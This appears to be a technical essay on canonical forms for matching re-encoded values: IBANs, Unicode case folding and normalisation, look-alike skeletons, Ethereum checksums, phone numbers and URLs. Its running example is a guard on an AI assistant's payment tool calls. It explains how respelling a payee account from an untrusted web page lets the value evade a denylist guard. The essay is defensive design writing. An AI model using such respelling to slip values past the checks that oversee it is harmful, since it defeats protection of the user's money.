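# Re-encoded values and content filters: how changes of case, prefix, spacing and number format defeat matching, and how canonical forms restore it

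## How filters compare values, and why one value has many spellings

In value matching, a program checks whether a value is among those it has stored. Mail servers match sender addresses against lists of known spammers, and banks match account numbers against those their customers have reported for fraud. Content filters like these usually compare text character by character, but most values have more than one correct spelling. For example, the sum 1250 can also be written 1,250.00, and a filter that has stored only the first spelling finds no match when it receives the second.

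A value is the thing meant, such as a particular bank account or sum of money. A representation is one way of writing it, and two representations are equivalent when they stand for the same value. For example, an international bank account number (IBAN) consists of a two-letter country code, two check digits that catch typing errors, and up to thirty further characters for the bank and the account. SWIFT, the banks' messaging cooperative, keeps the official list of national IBAN formats. Its *IBAN Registry* (2024) gives a sample account for each country in two spellings. The British sample is GB29NWBK60161331926819 in "electronic format" and GB29 NWBK 6016 1331 9268 19 in "print format". A character-by-character comparison treats these as two different accounts.

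### What counts as the same value

For some kinds of value, no rule about which spellings are equivalent will suit everyone. *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board document, sorts identifiers into three classes. "Absolute" identifiers, such as the binary form of an internet address, are equal only if every byte agrees. "Definite" identifiers have a single well-defined comparison rule. The "http" at the front of a web address, for example, matches in capitals as well as in small letters. "Indefinite" identifiers have no such rule. Thaler's example is human names, where each user would like the comparison to follow the habits of their own language. A filter on names will therefore make some errors however it is written, while a filter on account numbers at least has a right answer to aim at.

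Two different identifiers can also refer to the same thing, as when one person has a passport number and a driving licence number. Thaler mostly leaves such cases aside and asks only whether two identifiers are the same identifier. A payment filter cannot always be so strict. The sample account for Austria in the SWIFT registry has a domestic spelling, BLZ 19043 Kto 234573201, and an IBAN, AT611904300234573201. Removing the spaces does not turn one into the other, because the IBAN drops two labels and adds a country code, check digits and two padding zeros. Both identify the same account, so a fraud filter should treat them as one value, although a program that checks whether an IBAN field is filled in correctly should still distinguish them.

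### Canonical forms and their two errors

The usual remedy is to convert every representation to a canonical form, which is the single agreed representation for that value, and then to compare the canonical forms bit by bit. (It is also possible to write a rule that compares two spellings directly, with no preferred form. But a canonical form can serve as the key of an index, so a filter with a million stored accounts needs one lookup per payment instead of a million comparisons.) The function that does the converting is a canonicaliser. Call it n. The requirement on it fits in one line:

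n(a) = n(b) exactly when a and b represent the same value.

"Exactly when" sets two requirements, and a canonicaliser can fail either. If a and b represent the same value but n(a) and n(b) differ, the result is a missed variant. If a and b represent different values but n(a) and n(b) are equal, the result is a false merge. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter. A function that returns its input unchanged never merges anything but misses every respelling, while one that returns the word "same" for every input never misses a variant but merges everything. Thaler notes that the designer of a comparison can typically make one error rarer by accepting more of the other.

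The trade between false merges and missed variants does not always hold, though, because a canonicaliser can make both errors on the same kind of data. One that deletes every character except letters and digits works well on IBANs, turning the print format into the electronic format. On amounts of money, it turns both 1,250.00 and 125,000 into 125000, a false merge of two sums that differ by a factor of a hundred. It also leaves 1250 as it is, so it misses the match between 1250 and 1,250.00. Making the function stricter or looser will not help until it treats the values as amounts rather than strings of characters.

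This is why canonicalisers work best on typed fields, whose declared type tells the program what they hold, such as an account number or an amount. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a similar design in SkillGuard, a monitor that looks for changes in the outside software on which an AI agent's stored procedures depend. SkillGuard applies separate rules to version strings, package names and web addresses. Its designers kept the matching conservative, accepting that it would miss some renamed items, because more aggressive normalisation could have brought unrelated examples close to colliding.

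A canonicaliser should also be idempotent, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing, so n(n(x)) = n(x). The same value often passes through the function more than once, for example when one program cleans it before storing it and another cleans it again before comparing. Suppose a canonicaliser strips the spaces from an account number and puts "acct:" in front. One pass gives every account exactly one form, but a second pass adds another "acct:", and a value that has gone through twice no longer matches the same value that has gone through once. This cannot happen if n(x) is itself a valid spelling of the same value as x, because all spellings of a value must have the same canonical form, and therefore n(x) = n(n(x)). A program should also canonicalise before it validates. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that validate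 first.

### A payment as the running example

Suppose a person asks an assistant built on a language model to pay a bill. The assistant reads a web page that gives the account as GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 (a fictitious IBAN used as the standard example) and the amount as 1,250.00 pounds. It then makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program with named arguments. The account argument is GB82WEST12345698765432 and the amount argument is 1250. Both arguments have the same values as the page, but neither string appears on it.

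Before the payment runs, a guard, the component that approves or refuses the action, has to check the account number's origin, which the assistant cannot vouch for. The origin is the source the number came from, such as the user's request, a trusted record or a web page. The payment program itself is harmless, but a thief may have chosen the payee, since anyone can put an account number on a web page and a thief's account has valid check digits like any other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, notes more generally that legitimate tools can become unsafe when their parameters derive from untrusted sources. If the page spells the number differently from the call, a guard that searches the page for the exact string in the call finds nothing and does not connect the payment with the page.

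### Which error lets a bad value through

Whether a missed variant or a false merge is the dangerous error depends on what the filter does when it finds a match. Most lookups are of four kinds. Two check the value against a list that somebody has drawn up. The other two check where the value came from, by comparing it with everything received from sources of a certain kind.

| Lookup | Effect of a missed variant | Effect of a false merge | Error that lets a bad value through |
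|---|---|---|---|
| Block if the value is on a denylist | A listed value passes | The guard blocks a harmless value | Missed variant |
| Allow if the value is on an allowlist | The guard blocks an approved value | An unapproved value passes | False merge |
| Block if the value came from an untrusted source | A value from the web page passes | The guard blocks a value the user supplied | Missed variant |
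| Allow if the value came from a trusted source | The guard blocks a value the user supplied | A value from the web page passes | False merge |

The list lookups follow a small table by Thaler, who calls a missed variant a "false negative" and a false merge a "false positive". According to Thaler, the dangerous error can at worst cause elevation of privilege, where somebody gains a permission they should not have, while the other error can at worst cause denial of service, where somebody entitled to act is turned away. The same reasoning applies to the origin lookups, because they also act on a match or the lack of one.

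In the payment example, suppose a guard blocks any payee account found on a web page. It compares text, so if the account has spaces on the page but none in the call, the guard finds no match and the payment goes through. A guard that allows only accounts found in the user's own request or address book would correctly refuse this payment, because the specimen account is in neither. It would also refuse a payment the user had requested if the user typed the account with spaces, but that mistake would annoy the user without putting the money at risk. A defender who cannot list every spelling in advance therefore has some reason to prefer lookups that allow on a match, because an unforeseen spelling then causes a refusal. The drawback is that these lookups produce many wrong refusals, which people learn to click past.

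Those lookups can also merge unrelated values, which matters just as much. Suppose the user's request reads "pay the bill from the account ending 1250". The amount in the call, 1250, occurs in trusted text, so a guard that searches for the bare string would attribute to the user an amount that the web page chose. *PACE* (2026), a scheme for enforcing limits on what agents may do with values from a given source, rules out byte equality as a test of identity because it would merge unrelated values. Matching alone can establish that two strings stand for the same number, but not that the number came from the same source.

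A comparison rule that is right for one lookup can be wrong for another, because the dangerous error differs. Elevation of privilege is almost always the worse outcome, and Thaler observes that the standard for web addresses therefore aims to strictly avoid false positives while keeping false negatives few. That suits a system that grants access on a match. A denylist that uses the same rule lets something through with each false negative.

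*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict matching rule for one purpose and a loose one for another. The paper studies how well language models judge the arguments of tool calls, which required tracing each argument to the text it came from. The basic search for that text is case-sensitive and finds a number only where it stands by itself, so a search for 10 skips both 2010 and 10.5. Looser rules would have traced some values to text they did not come from. One test set also needed wrong values planted beside right ones, and a "wrong" value that was only a respelling of the right one would have spoiled the test. The study therefore discarded every case in which the two values became equal after lower-casing and removing everything but letters and digits. This is the same function that merged £1,250.00 with £125,000 above, but it is sensible here because a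 false merge loses only a test example.

### Respelling without intent

Ordinary use produces too many changed spellings for a guard to treat them as a warning sign and refuse any value that matches a known one only after conversion. Thaler describes how an identifier may take a different form each time it is generated, distributed and used. It may be printed at first, then read out over the telephone or copied from a business card, then typed into a program. Nordea's *IBAN and BBAN*, a customer guidance page from the Nordic bank, explains that people commonly write IBANs with spaces for legibility, and tells customers to remove the spaces when they pay. Anyone who follows that advice produces the mismatch in the payment example.

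Language models have to respell values when they call tools, because a tool's description often requires a particular format that the user seldom knows. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests this, with format rules for details such as lower case, spacing and the number of commas. Its user queries come from versions of the functions without those rules, so that the queries don't already satisfy the format, and a model fails the test if it copies the user's spelling instead of converting it.

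Ma and colleagues count reformatting among the normal ways a correct value reaches a call, along with copying, taking a value from an earlier tool's output, filling in a default and inferring. To recognise a reformatted value, they allow one change before comparing, either lower-casing and collapsing whitespace or reading both sides as the same date, number or true-or-false value. This is a reasonable small canonicaliser, but it probably misses the specimen account number. "Collapsing" usually means shrinking a run of spaces to a single space, so GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 would keep its gaps and not match the compact spelling in the call.

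In FinTrace, one of the study's benchmarks, made up of financial queries, 45% of the argument values for which these rules found no source were correct. A guard that treated every unmatched value as wrong would therefore have rejected many correct arguments. The figure is a poor guide to how often an unmatched value is correct in ordinary traffic, because Ma and colleagues created the wrong calls by changing one argument in each correct call. Some of the correct values were also surely inferred rather than respelled.

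The software between the model and the tool can alter values too. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines this path, where at each step one program turns the call into text and the next parses it. When a command line goes through the parser a second time, its quotation marks can disappear, so that console.log("test") arrives as console.log(test). This unintended change alters the line's meaning as well as its spelling.

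So a mismatch in spelling is poor evidence of an attack, and an attacker may not need to cause one. In the payment example, whoever wrote the web page only had to print an account number the way banks do. The assistant tidied away the spaces and the comma, and as a result the guard looking for that account missed it.

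## Letter case and equivalent characters

A guard that strips the spaces from account numbers can still miss one because of letter case. If a web page prints the specimen account as gb82 west 1234 5698 7654 32 and the call contains GB82WEST12345698765432, six letters still differ after the spaces are removed. Many programs lower-case both strings before comparing them. This works for an IBAN, which contains only digits and the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but not for payee names such as Weiß or Işık. It also damages access tokens, which are case-sensitive.

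### Lower-casing and case folding

The simplest method, ASCII lower-casing, converts only the letters A to Z to lower case. It is named after the 128-character American code, which has no accented letters. Phillips (2021), in *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, a note from the web standards body W3C, accepts this method only for vocabularies that consist entirely of ASCII characters. With other text, its results are hard to predict. For example, green matches GREEN, but the German grüß matches GRüß and not GRÜSS.

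A better routine lower-cases every letter that has a small form in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. This handles ü but not ß, because GRÜSS becomes grüss, which doesn't match grüß. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, therefore defines a separate operation for comparing text, called case folding. Its designers grouped the characters that turn into one another under any change of case, then chose one form to represent each group. Since ß becomes SS in capitals, it folds to ss, so heiß, heiss and HEISS all become heiss. Many programming languages offer both operations under similar names. UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* shows that in Python, `lower()` turns Straße into straße, while `casefold()` gives strasse.

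Unicode also defines a "simple" folding for programs that cannot let a string grow. It replaces each character with exactly one other, so it cannot turn ß into ss, and Phillips considers it unsuitable for the web. Cherokee folds to capitals rather than small letters, because its small letters entered Unicode later and the Consortium had promised that folded text would stay folded in later versions.

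Lower-casing has a different problem in Greek. The capital sigma, Σ, becomes ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere, so correct lower-casing depends on the neighbouring letters. A program that converts one character at a time turns ΌΣΟΣ into όσοσ, which does not match the usual spelling, όσος. Case folding avoids this by mapping all three sigmas to σ. Because the result doesn't depend on the surrounding text, a filter can fold a value on its own and still find it inside a folded page.

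The default folding also fails for Turkish, which has a dotted i, whose capital is İ, and a dotless ı, whose capital is I. The city name Diyarbakır contains both and is written DİYARBAKIR in capitals. The default folding turns I into i, which is correct for English, but leaves ı alone, so the two spellings do not match. Unicode has an alternative table for Turkic languages that folds these letters correctly, but it turns the English word FILE into fıle.

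The right table depends on the language of the text, and the Unicode Consortium points out that programs often lack this information. For file systems and other settings without language labels, it requires one fixed folding for all text, because searches fail when an index is built under one set of rules and searched under another. A guard also needs one fixed folding. Java's ordinary lower-casing function follows the computer's language setting unless the programmer names a language, so the same guard could give different results on computers set to Turkish and to English.

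### The four normalisation forms

Some differences between strings are unrelated to case and invisible on screen. Unicode has a single character for Ç (U+00C7), but a program can also write it as a plain C followed by a combining cedilla (U+0327), a mark that attaches to the letter before it. Unicode calls two sequences canonically equivalent when they represent the same abstract character and should look and behave alike. The ohm sign and the Greek capital omega are another such pair. The Unicode Consortium advises that programs always treat canonically equivalent strings as equal.

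Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share a basic identity but may differ in appearance or use, such as the single character ﬁ, a printer's ligature, and the two letters fi. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), Annex 15 of the standard, describes four normalization forms. They differ in whether they join letters with their marks or separate them, and in whether they also erase compatibility differences.

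| Form | Either spelling of Ç becomes | The ligature ﬁ becomes |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | one character, Ç | ﬁ (no change) |
| NFD | two characters, C and a cedilla | ﬁ (no change) |
| NFKC | one character, Ç | two letters, f and i |
| NFKD | two characters, C and a cedilla | two letters, f and i |

In the names NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD, C stands for composition and D for decomposition. K stands for compatibility, since C was already in use. To produce any form, a program first splits every character into its parts, also using the compatibility table if the form has a K. It then sorts the marks on each letter into a fixed order, so that a q with a dot above and a dot below is encoded the same way whichever dot the writer typed first. For NFC and NFKC, it then recombines letters and marks where it can.

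All four Unicode normalisation forms are idempotent, and none of them changes ASCII text. Joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one, for instance when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with a combining accent. A canonicaliser that builds a key from several fields should therefore normalise after joining them.

NFC is safe for almost any text that a filter compares, but NFKC catches more variants. For example, it converts the wide digits on a Japanese invoice to ordinary digits, and the no-break spaces that keep an IBAN on one line to ordinary spaces. Whistler warns against applying the K forms blindly, because they can remove distinctions that affect meaning. Phillips gives the example of 8½, which becomes 81⁄2. Superscripts are worse for a payment filter, since 10⁹ becomes 109. A program that reads amounts should reject fractions and superscripts before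 applying NFKC.

### Why the order matters

A caseless comparison of international text needs both folding and normalising. If one string has Å as a single character and the other has A followed by a combining ring, folding turns the first into a single å and the second into "a" followed by the ring, so they still differ. Folding can also take text out of normal form, so the Unicode Consortium's definition normalises after folding.

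It normalises before folding as well, because of one Greek mark. Ancient Greek writes a small iota under some vowels, and folding turns this mark into a full letter, ι. If an accent comes after the iota mark in the string, the accent ends up on the new letter instead of on the vowel. Normalising first moves the accent ahead of the mark, and the fault disappears. The full rule is that X and Y match without regard to case when

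NFD(fold(NFD(X))) = NFD(fold(NFD(Y))).

Compatibility matching needs another round. Unicode has a single character, ㎒, for the abbreviation of megahertz. Folding leaves it alone, but NFKD then expands it to MHz, which has capitals in it, while the typed letters MHz have already become mhz. A program that stops there misses the match. It is not idempotent either, since a second pass would change its own output from MHz to mhz. The standard's definition therefore folds and normalises again:

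NFKD(fold(NFKD(fold(NFD(X))))).

Few programmers would get this right on their own, so the Consortium publishes a mapping, NFKC_Casefold, that contains the result of the repeated steps. To compare identifiers, a program applies NFD and then this mapping. Phillips advises against compatibility folding for web formats in general, so NFKC_Casefold is better suited to identifier fields than to whole pages of prose.

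### Invisible characters

Unicode also contains characters that are usually invisible. A soft hyphen marks a place where a word may break at the end of a line. A zero-width space marks a word boundary in languages such as Thai, which do not put spaces between words. Other invisible characters control the direction of text or how neighbouring letters join. People copy these characters from documents without knowing it, and Phillips notes that matches that should succeed then fail mysteriously. An account number looks the same with or without a soft hyphen in the middle, and a checker must treat the two versions as equal.

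The four normalisation forms generally do not remove invisible characters, but NFKC_Casefold deletes everything with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which covers nearly all of them. Deletion is very unlikely to damage an account number, because no invisible character belongs there, but it can damage ordinary words. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from connecting, and Phillips gives a pair of words, تنها ("alone") and تن‌ها ("bodies"), that differ only by this character. In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and without it the first word looks wrong to readers.

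*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), Unicode's Technical Standard 39, therefore recommends that systems meant to accept natural words allow the two joiners, but only in positions where a language needs them. The standard's general security profile has excluded both by default since version 15.0.

### Look-alike characters and the skeleton

The Cyrillic а and the Latin a look the same in most fonts, but they are different letters, and no normalisation form joins them. Unicode's designers had good reason to keep look-alikes apart. The Latin capital B and the Greek capital Beta are also indistinguishable in print, but their lower-case forms are b and β, so a program could not lower-case a shared character correctly. To a filter, paypal with two Cyrillic letters is therefore a different value from the ordinary paypal, and merging them in a canonicaliser would be a mistake.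 Hadley and Pournader define the "skeleton" of a string to test the separate question of whether a person would take one for the other.

The program first puts the characters into the order in which a reader would see them. This changes nothing unless the text has right-to-left writing, such as Hebrew or Arabic, or the invisible controls that reverse direction. Then it carries out four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, so that accents stand apart from their letters.
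2. Delete the default-ignorable characters, which include the joiners and the soft hyphen.
3. Replace each character with its prototype from a published table. The Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a, œ becomes o and e, and the digit 1 becomes a small l.
4. Apply NFD again, because the replacements may have disturbed the order of the marks.

Two strings are "confusable" if their skeletons are equal. The first two steps leave "paypal" spelled with Cyrillic letters unchanged, and the third converts it to the ordinary spelling.

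A record has to keep the original value as well as its skeleton. Once 1 has become l, nobody can tell from the skeleton which of the two the original contained, so a payment program that kept only the skeleton of an account number could not recover the number. The table also changes between versions of Unicode, so two programs with different versions can compute different skeletons for the same string. The manual of a Perl module on MetaCPAN says that skeletons are not for display, storage or transmission. Hadley and Pournader allow a database to keep skeletons in an index if it recomputes them at every Unicode update, but they say that nobody should use the mappings to normalise identifiers.

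The skeleton can also conflict with normalisation. The blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, counts the characters that the look-alike table and NFKC map differently. For example, NFKC maps the long s (ſ) of old printing to s, because it is an s, but the look-alike table maps it to f, which it resembles more to a modern eye.

In a guard, the skeleton works best as an alarm. If a new payee has the same skeleton as one in the user's address book but a different canonical form, the guard can hold the payment and show the user both names. An allowlist that matched on skeletons would accept imitations, because an imitation has the same skeleton as the original. Hadley and Pournader warn that the table links so many Latin and Cyrillic letters that it flags many legitimate words. Their example is the Latin "circle", which has an all-Cyrillic double that is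 proper in a Russian domain name and suspicious only in front of .com. Checking whether a name mixes scripts produces fewer alarms, but it misses imitations written entirely in Cyrillic.

### Values in which case carries information

Everything so far has assumed that a change of case leaves the value alone. For the following kinds of value, that is false or uncertain:

- Base64 tokens. Base64 writes binary data with 64 characters, and the capitals and small letters stand for different numbers. The string QUJD decodes to the letters ABC, whereas qujd decodes to three unrelated bytes.
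- Base58 addresses, which Bitcoin uses. Base58 omits four easily confused characters (zero, capital O, capital I and small l) but keeps both cases of most other letters. Lower-casing an address that contains an L produces a character the alphabet doesn't have.
- File paths. Linux normally treats Report.txt and report.txt as two files, while Windows and macOS normally treat them as one.
- The part of an email address before the @ sign. Formally it is case-sensitive, although most mail servers ignore the difference.
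- Field names in JSON, the usual text format for tool calls, which some programs match without regard to case and others match exactly.

The damage from case folding depends on the length of the value. Two long Bitcoin addresses are very unlikely to become equal by accident, so folding one usually produces a string that no longer identifies any account. Short codes do collide, because folding leaves far fewer possible values. A seven-character code drawn from 62 letters and digits has about 3.5 trillion possible values, but only 78 billion remain after lower-casing, so on average 45 codes share each folded form.

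Hadley and Pournader observe that a filter cannot ask a mail server whether it treats mark@macchiato.com and Mark@macchiato.com as one mailbox. Some programs keep lists of providers known to ignore case or dots. A filter without such a list should fold the case of addresses on a denylist but not on an allowlist, where folding could admit a stranger whose address differs only in case. Case never matters in the domain after the @ sign, so folding it is always correct.

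### Ethereum addresses: verify, then fold

In some values, letter case doesn't affect the meaning but is still worth checking before a program discards it. An address on Ethereum, a blockchain network for payments and programs, consists of 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, in either case), usually after the prefix 0x. Ethereum's original addresses had no protection against typing errors. *Retrofitting error detection* (2025) explains that a Bitcoin address includes a checksum for this purpose, the first four bytes of a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. Adding digits to Ethereum's addresses would have broken existing software, so the proposal *Mixed-case checksum address encoding* (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016), generally known as EIP-55, put a checksum into the choice of capitals.

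axelbase's *Ethereum EIP-55 Checksum Explained* sets out the procedure. The program lower-cases the 40 digits and computes their hash with a function called Keccak-256. It then goes through the address and the hash side by side. Where the address has a letter and the hash has a digit of 8 or more in the same position, the letter becomes a capital. Otherwise it stays small. One of the proposal's test addresses comes out as

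0x5aAeb6053F3E94C9b9A09f33669435E7Ef1BeAed

and software that doesn't know the rule reads it as the same address in small letters.

The strength of the check is easy to estimate. If someone mistypes a digit, the hash changes completely, and the capitals agree with the new hash only by chance. A random hexadecimal digit is a numeral with probability 10/16, in which case there is nothing to check, and a letter with probability 6/16, in which case its size is right half the time. The chance that all 40 positions agree is therefore

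(10/16 + 6/16 × 1/2)⁴⁰ = (13/16)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00025,

or about one in 4,000. This protects against slips and not against thieves, who can compute the right capitals for their own addresses.

A canonicaliser should verify the checksum carried by an address's capital letters before converting the address to lowercase for comparison. Converting first destroys the checksum, so the guard can no longer use it to detect a mistyped address. This exception to the rule of canonicalising before validating applies only to the checksum, and list lookups still come after the conversion. The guard should refuse a mixed-case address that fails the check.

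Addresses entirely in lowercase are ambiguous. Most come from software that never added a checksum, so a guard has to accept them unchecked. A few have a correct checksum that happens to contain no capitals, such as 0xde709f2102306220921060314715629080e2fb77, which is in the proposal's test list. Docs.rs' *recon-cli 0.92.2*, the published code of a small command-line tool, has a test requiring the tool to report this address as valid but without a checksum. The report is wrong about the checksum, but this does no harm because the tool still accepts the address.

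A variant of the scheme makes the correct capitals depend on the network. *Add chain id to mixed-case checksum address encoding* (Rizzo, 2018), a draft proposal, includes the network's identifying number in the hash so that a wallet can detect an address copied from the wrong network. RSK, another network with the same address format, has adopted it. A guard that applies only the original rule would reject most correct RSK addresses, so it needs the network's identity before it verifies. It should also store the network with the case-folded digits if the same address on two networks counts as two payees.

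### What aggressive folding costs

Every distinction these steps remove is one that somebody uses, and English text loses least. Case folding gives the German surnames Weiß and Weiss a single form, although they belong to different families. Some programs also delete all accents by applying NFD and discarding the combining marks. French usually remains readable, but Hindi loses vowels because Unicode encodes many of its vowel signs as combining marks too. Scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Japanese have no letter case, so their users gain nothing from case folding but still lose distinctions through compatibility mapping and the removal of joiners.

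Restricting a filter to ASCII rules shifts the errors to people whose names contain non-ASCII letters. MÜLLER then fails to match Müller, although MILLER still matches Miller. Phillips generally recommends that web formats match identifiers without folding or normalising them, and keep names that users see case-sensitive. A denylist of names cannot follow that advice because it has to fold, so it will more often wrongly stop people whose names lose the most distinctions in folding.

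The Unicode Consortium advises keeping the original string and storing the folded copy beside it for fast comparison. If Weiss then matches an entry for Weiß, a reviewer can still see that the two spellings differ and that the match came from the folding.

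## Prefixes, separators and whitespace in identifiers

Spellings of an identifier also differ in the characters before and between its main parts, such as the spaces in a printed account number or the +44 before a British telephone number. Some of these characters only make the identifier easier to read, while others are part of the value. The table lists spellings that a checker must treat as equal, each beside its canonical form.

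| Identifier | Equivalent spellings | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account (IBAN) | GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, gb82west12345698765432 | GB82WEST12345698765432 |
| Telephone number | 0044 20 7946 0958, +44 (0)20 7946 0958, and 020 7946 0958 within Britain | +442079460958 |
| Web address | `HTTP://Example.COM:80/a/../%7Euser` | `http://example.com/~user` |
| Internet address (IPv6) | 2001:0db8:0:0:1:0:0:1, 2001:DB8:0:0:1::1 | 2001:db8::1:0:0:1 |
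| Hexadecimal string | 1F4A, 0X1f4a | 0x1f4a |

### Trimming, collapsing and deleting whitespace

Trimming removes whitespace from both ends of a string, collapsing replaces each run of whitespace with a single space, and deleting removes all whitespace. For example, if someone copies the specimen account number with a stray space in front and a double space after the first group, the string is ·GB82··WEST·1234·5698·7654·32, where each dot stands for a space.

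| Operation | Result | Values it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | GB82··WEST·1234·5698·7654·32 | Passwords and file names that begin or end with a space |
| Collapsing | ·GB82·WEST·1234·5698·7654·32 | Records in which a field's position on the line matters |
| Deleting | GB82WEST12345698765432 | Names, postal addresses and lists |

Only deleting the spaces in an IBAN produces its canonical form, and this is safe because the electronic format has no spaces. In postal addresses, deleting spaces can make different addresses identical. For example, "Flat 1 23 High Street" and "Flat 12 3 High Street" both become "Flat123HighStreet". Deletion also joins neighbouring values, so a program must separate two telephone numbers in the same field before deleting spaces.

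Collapsing repeated spaces usually does no harm to names and addresses, but it corrupts fixed-width records. If an account number always starts at the twentieth character, for example, collapsing the spaces before it moves it to the left.

Programming languages also differ in which characters they treat as whitespace. Python's `strip()` removes a no-break space from the end of a string, while Java's `trim()` and its newer `strip()` both leave it there. A canonicaliser that applies NFKC first avoids the difference, since NFKC turns no-break spaces into ordinary spaces. It should also delete tabs and line breaks, since an email program may wrap a long account number onto a second line.

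### Bank accounts and the mod-97 check

ISO's *Financial services — International bank account number (IBAN)* (2020) allows only letters and digits in an IBAN, so the electronic format, which has no spaces, is the natural canonical form. A canonicaliser should delete spaces wherever they occur instead of expecting groups of four, because print formats differ between countries. The Egyptian sample in SWIFT's registry, for example, has no spaces even in its print format.

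The standard also defines a check that a program can run on the result. For the specimen account, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Delete the spaces from GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, which gives GB82WEST12345698765432.
2. Convert any small letters to capitals. The specimen has none.
3. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST12345698765432GB82.
4. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here W is 32, E is 14, S is 28, T is 29, G is 16 and B is 11, so the string becomes 3214282912345698765432161182.
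5. Divide by 97. If the remainder is 1, the number is valid.

The number in step 4 has 28 digits, too many for the integers that most programs use, but a program can do the division in pieces. It finds the remainder of the first nine digits, writes that remainder in front of the next seven digits, and repeats until no digits are left:

- 321428291 leaves 70.
- 702345698 leaves 29.
- 297654321 leaves 24.
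- 2461182 leaves 1.

This works because replacing the leading digits with their remainder changes the whole number by a multiple of 97. The final remainder is 1 because the bank chose check digits that produce it. With 00 in place of 82, the remainder would be 16, which the bank subtracts from 98 to get 82.

A remainder of 1 after division by 97 is good evidence that the canonicaliser removed only decoration. Changing one digit changes the number by a digit from 1 to 9 times a power of ten, and swapping two different neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times such an amount. Neither difference is divisible by 97, so the check catches every error of these two kinds. A random corruption passes about once in 97 times.

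Checks on the format catch other failures. If a program deletes the punctuation from "IBAN: GB82 WEST…" but keeps the label, the result has letters in the third and fourth places, where the check digits belong. If it reads only the first line of a wrapped number, the result is too short, since British IBANs always have 22 characters. The length check needs an up-to-date list of countries. SWIFT's March 2024 edition of the list was release 97, and its *Standards resources* page now offers release 103.

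Changing a letter's case does not change the remainder, because step 4 converts a small letter and its capital to the same number. ISO permits small letters in the account part, so in principle upper-casing could be wrong and the result would still pass the check. In practice, banks treat small and capital letters as the same.

The IBAN mod-97 check also accepts some wrong check digits. In the fictitious account GB02 WEST 1234 5698 7654 17, changing 02 to 99 adds 97 to the number being checked. Both versions leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, so both pass, but a denylist containing only one would miss the other. ISO's calculation only produces check digits from 02 to 98, and the 2020 edition added a note stating this range. A canonicaliser should therefore reject 00, 01 and 99.

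Like the Austrian account number, other domestic numbers need more than their separators removed to become IBANs. The Israeli sample in SWIFT's registry is 10-800-99999999, where the hyphens separate the bank, the branch and the account. Its IBAN is IL62 0108 0000 0009 9999 999, with the bank padded to three digits and the account to thirteen. A program has to pad the parts before joining them, because if it deleted the hyphens first, it could not distinguish bank 10, branch 800 from bank 108, branch 00.

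The British sample, 60-16-13 31926819, lacks the letters NWBK that appear in its IBAN, so the program also needs a table of banks to supply them. According to ISO, only the bank that holds an account may generate its IBAN. A guard can compute an IBAN to compare two spellings of an account number, but it should not pay to an IBAN it has computed itself.

### Telephone numbers

The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation E.164 defines an international telephone number as a country code followed by a national number, with at most fifteen digits in all. The usual canonical form puts a plus sign in front and no separators between the digits. A canonicaliser can reach it in four steps:

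1. Cut off any extension, such as "ext. 12". Otherwise the next step may add its digits to the number.
2. Remove a zero in brackets after the country code, and then all spaces, hyphens and other brackets.
3. If the number begins with the prefix for calling abroad, replace that prefix with a plus sign. The prefix is 00 in most countries and 011 in North America.
4. If the number is in national form, remove the trunk prefix, which callers dial only within the country, and add the country code. In Britain the trunk prefix is 0 and the country code is 44.

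Step 2 has to remove the bracketed zero before the other punctuation. In +44 (0)20 7946 0958, the zero is dialled only within Britain, and a program that deletes just the brackets produces +4402079460958, which is not a working number. Always dropping a zero after the country code would also fail, because Italian landline numbers keep theirs, as in Rome's +39 06.

Step 4 requires knowing the country. A number made up of 030 and seven more digits can belong to Berlin (+49 30) or Utrecht (+31 30). Telephone numbers have no check digits, so a canonicaliser that applies the wrong country code produces a well-formed number that may belong to a stranger. It can check only whether the length and area code are valid for that country code.

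### Web addresses

The standard for web addresses, RFC 3986, describes several conversions that preserve the meaning of an address. Here they are applied in turn to `HTTP://Example.COM:80/a/./b/../%7Euser%2a`.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower-case the scheme and the host | `http://example.com:80/a/./b/../%7Euser%2a` |
| Remove the default port, 80 for http | `http://example.com/a/./b/../%7Euser%2a` |
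| Tidy the percent-encoding | `http://example.com/a/./b/../~user%2A` |
| Remove the dot segments | `http://example.com/a/~user%2A` |

Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. Letters, digits and the four marks `-`, `.`, `_` and `~` never need encoding, so the third step decodes them. It leaves other characters encoded and capitalizes their hexadecimal digits. %2F has to stay encoded because it represents a slash inside a name, whereas a plain slash separates two names. An encoded percent sign, %25, also stays. Decoding it could create a new code that a second pass would decode, so the function would not be idempotent.

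The dot segments come last because a period may be encoded. They work as in file paths, where one dot means the current folder and two dots mean the folder above.

Without the default port for an unfamiliar scheme, a program cannot determine whether an address with a port is equivalent to the same address without one. Thaler considers it safest to treat such addresses as invalid. If matches only grant access, he accepts a plain case-sensitive comparison, which misses some variants.

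The four steps do not resolve every difference in spelling. Thaler asks whether addresses ending in /foo, /foo? and /foo?bar are equal, and whether the order of the parameters after the question mark matters. The standard does not settle either point, so sorting the parameters is reasonable only for sites known to ignore their order. Security comparisons usually drop the fragment, the part after a # sign that marks a place within a page.

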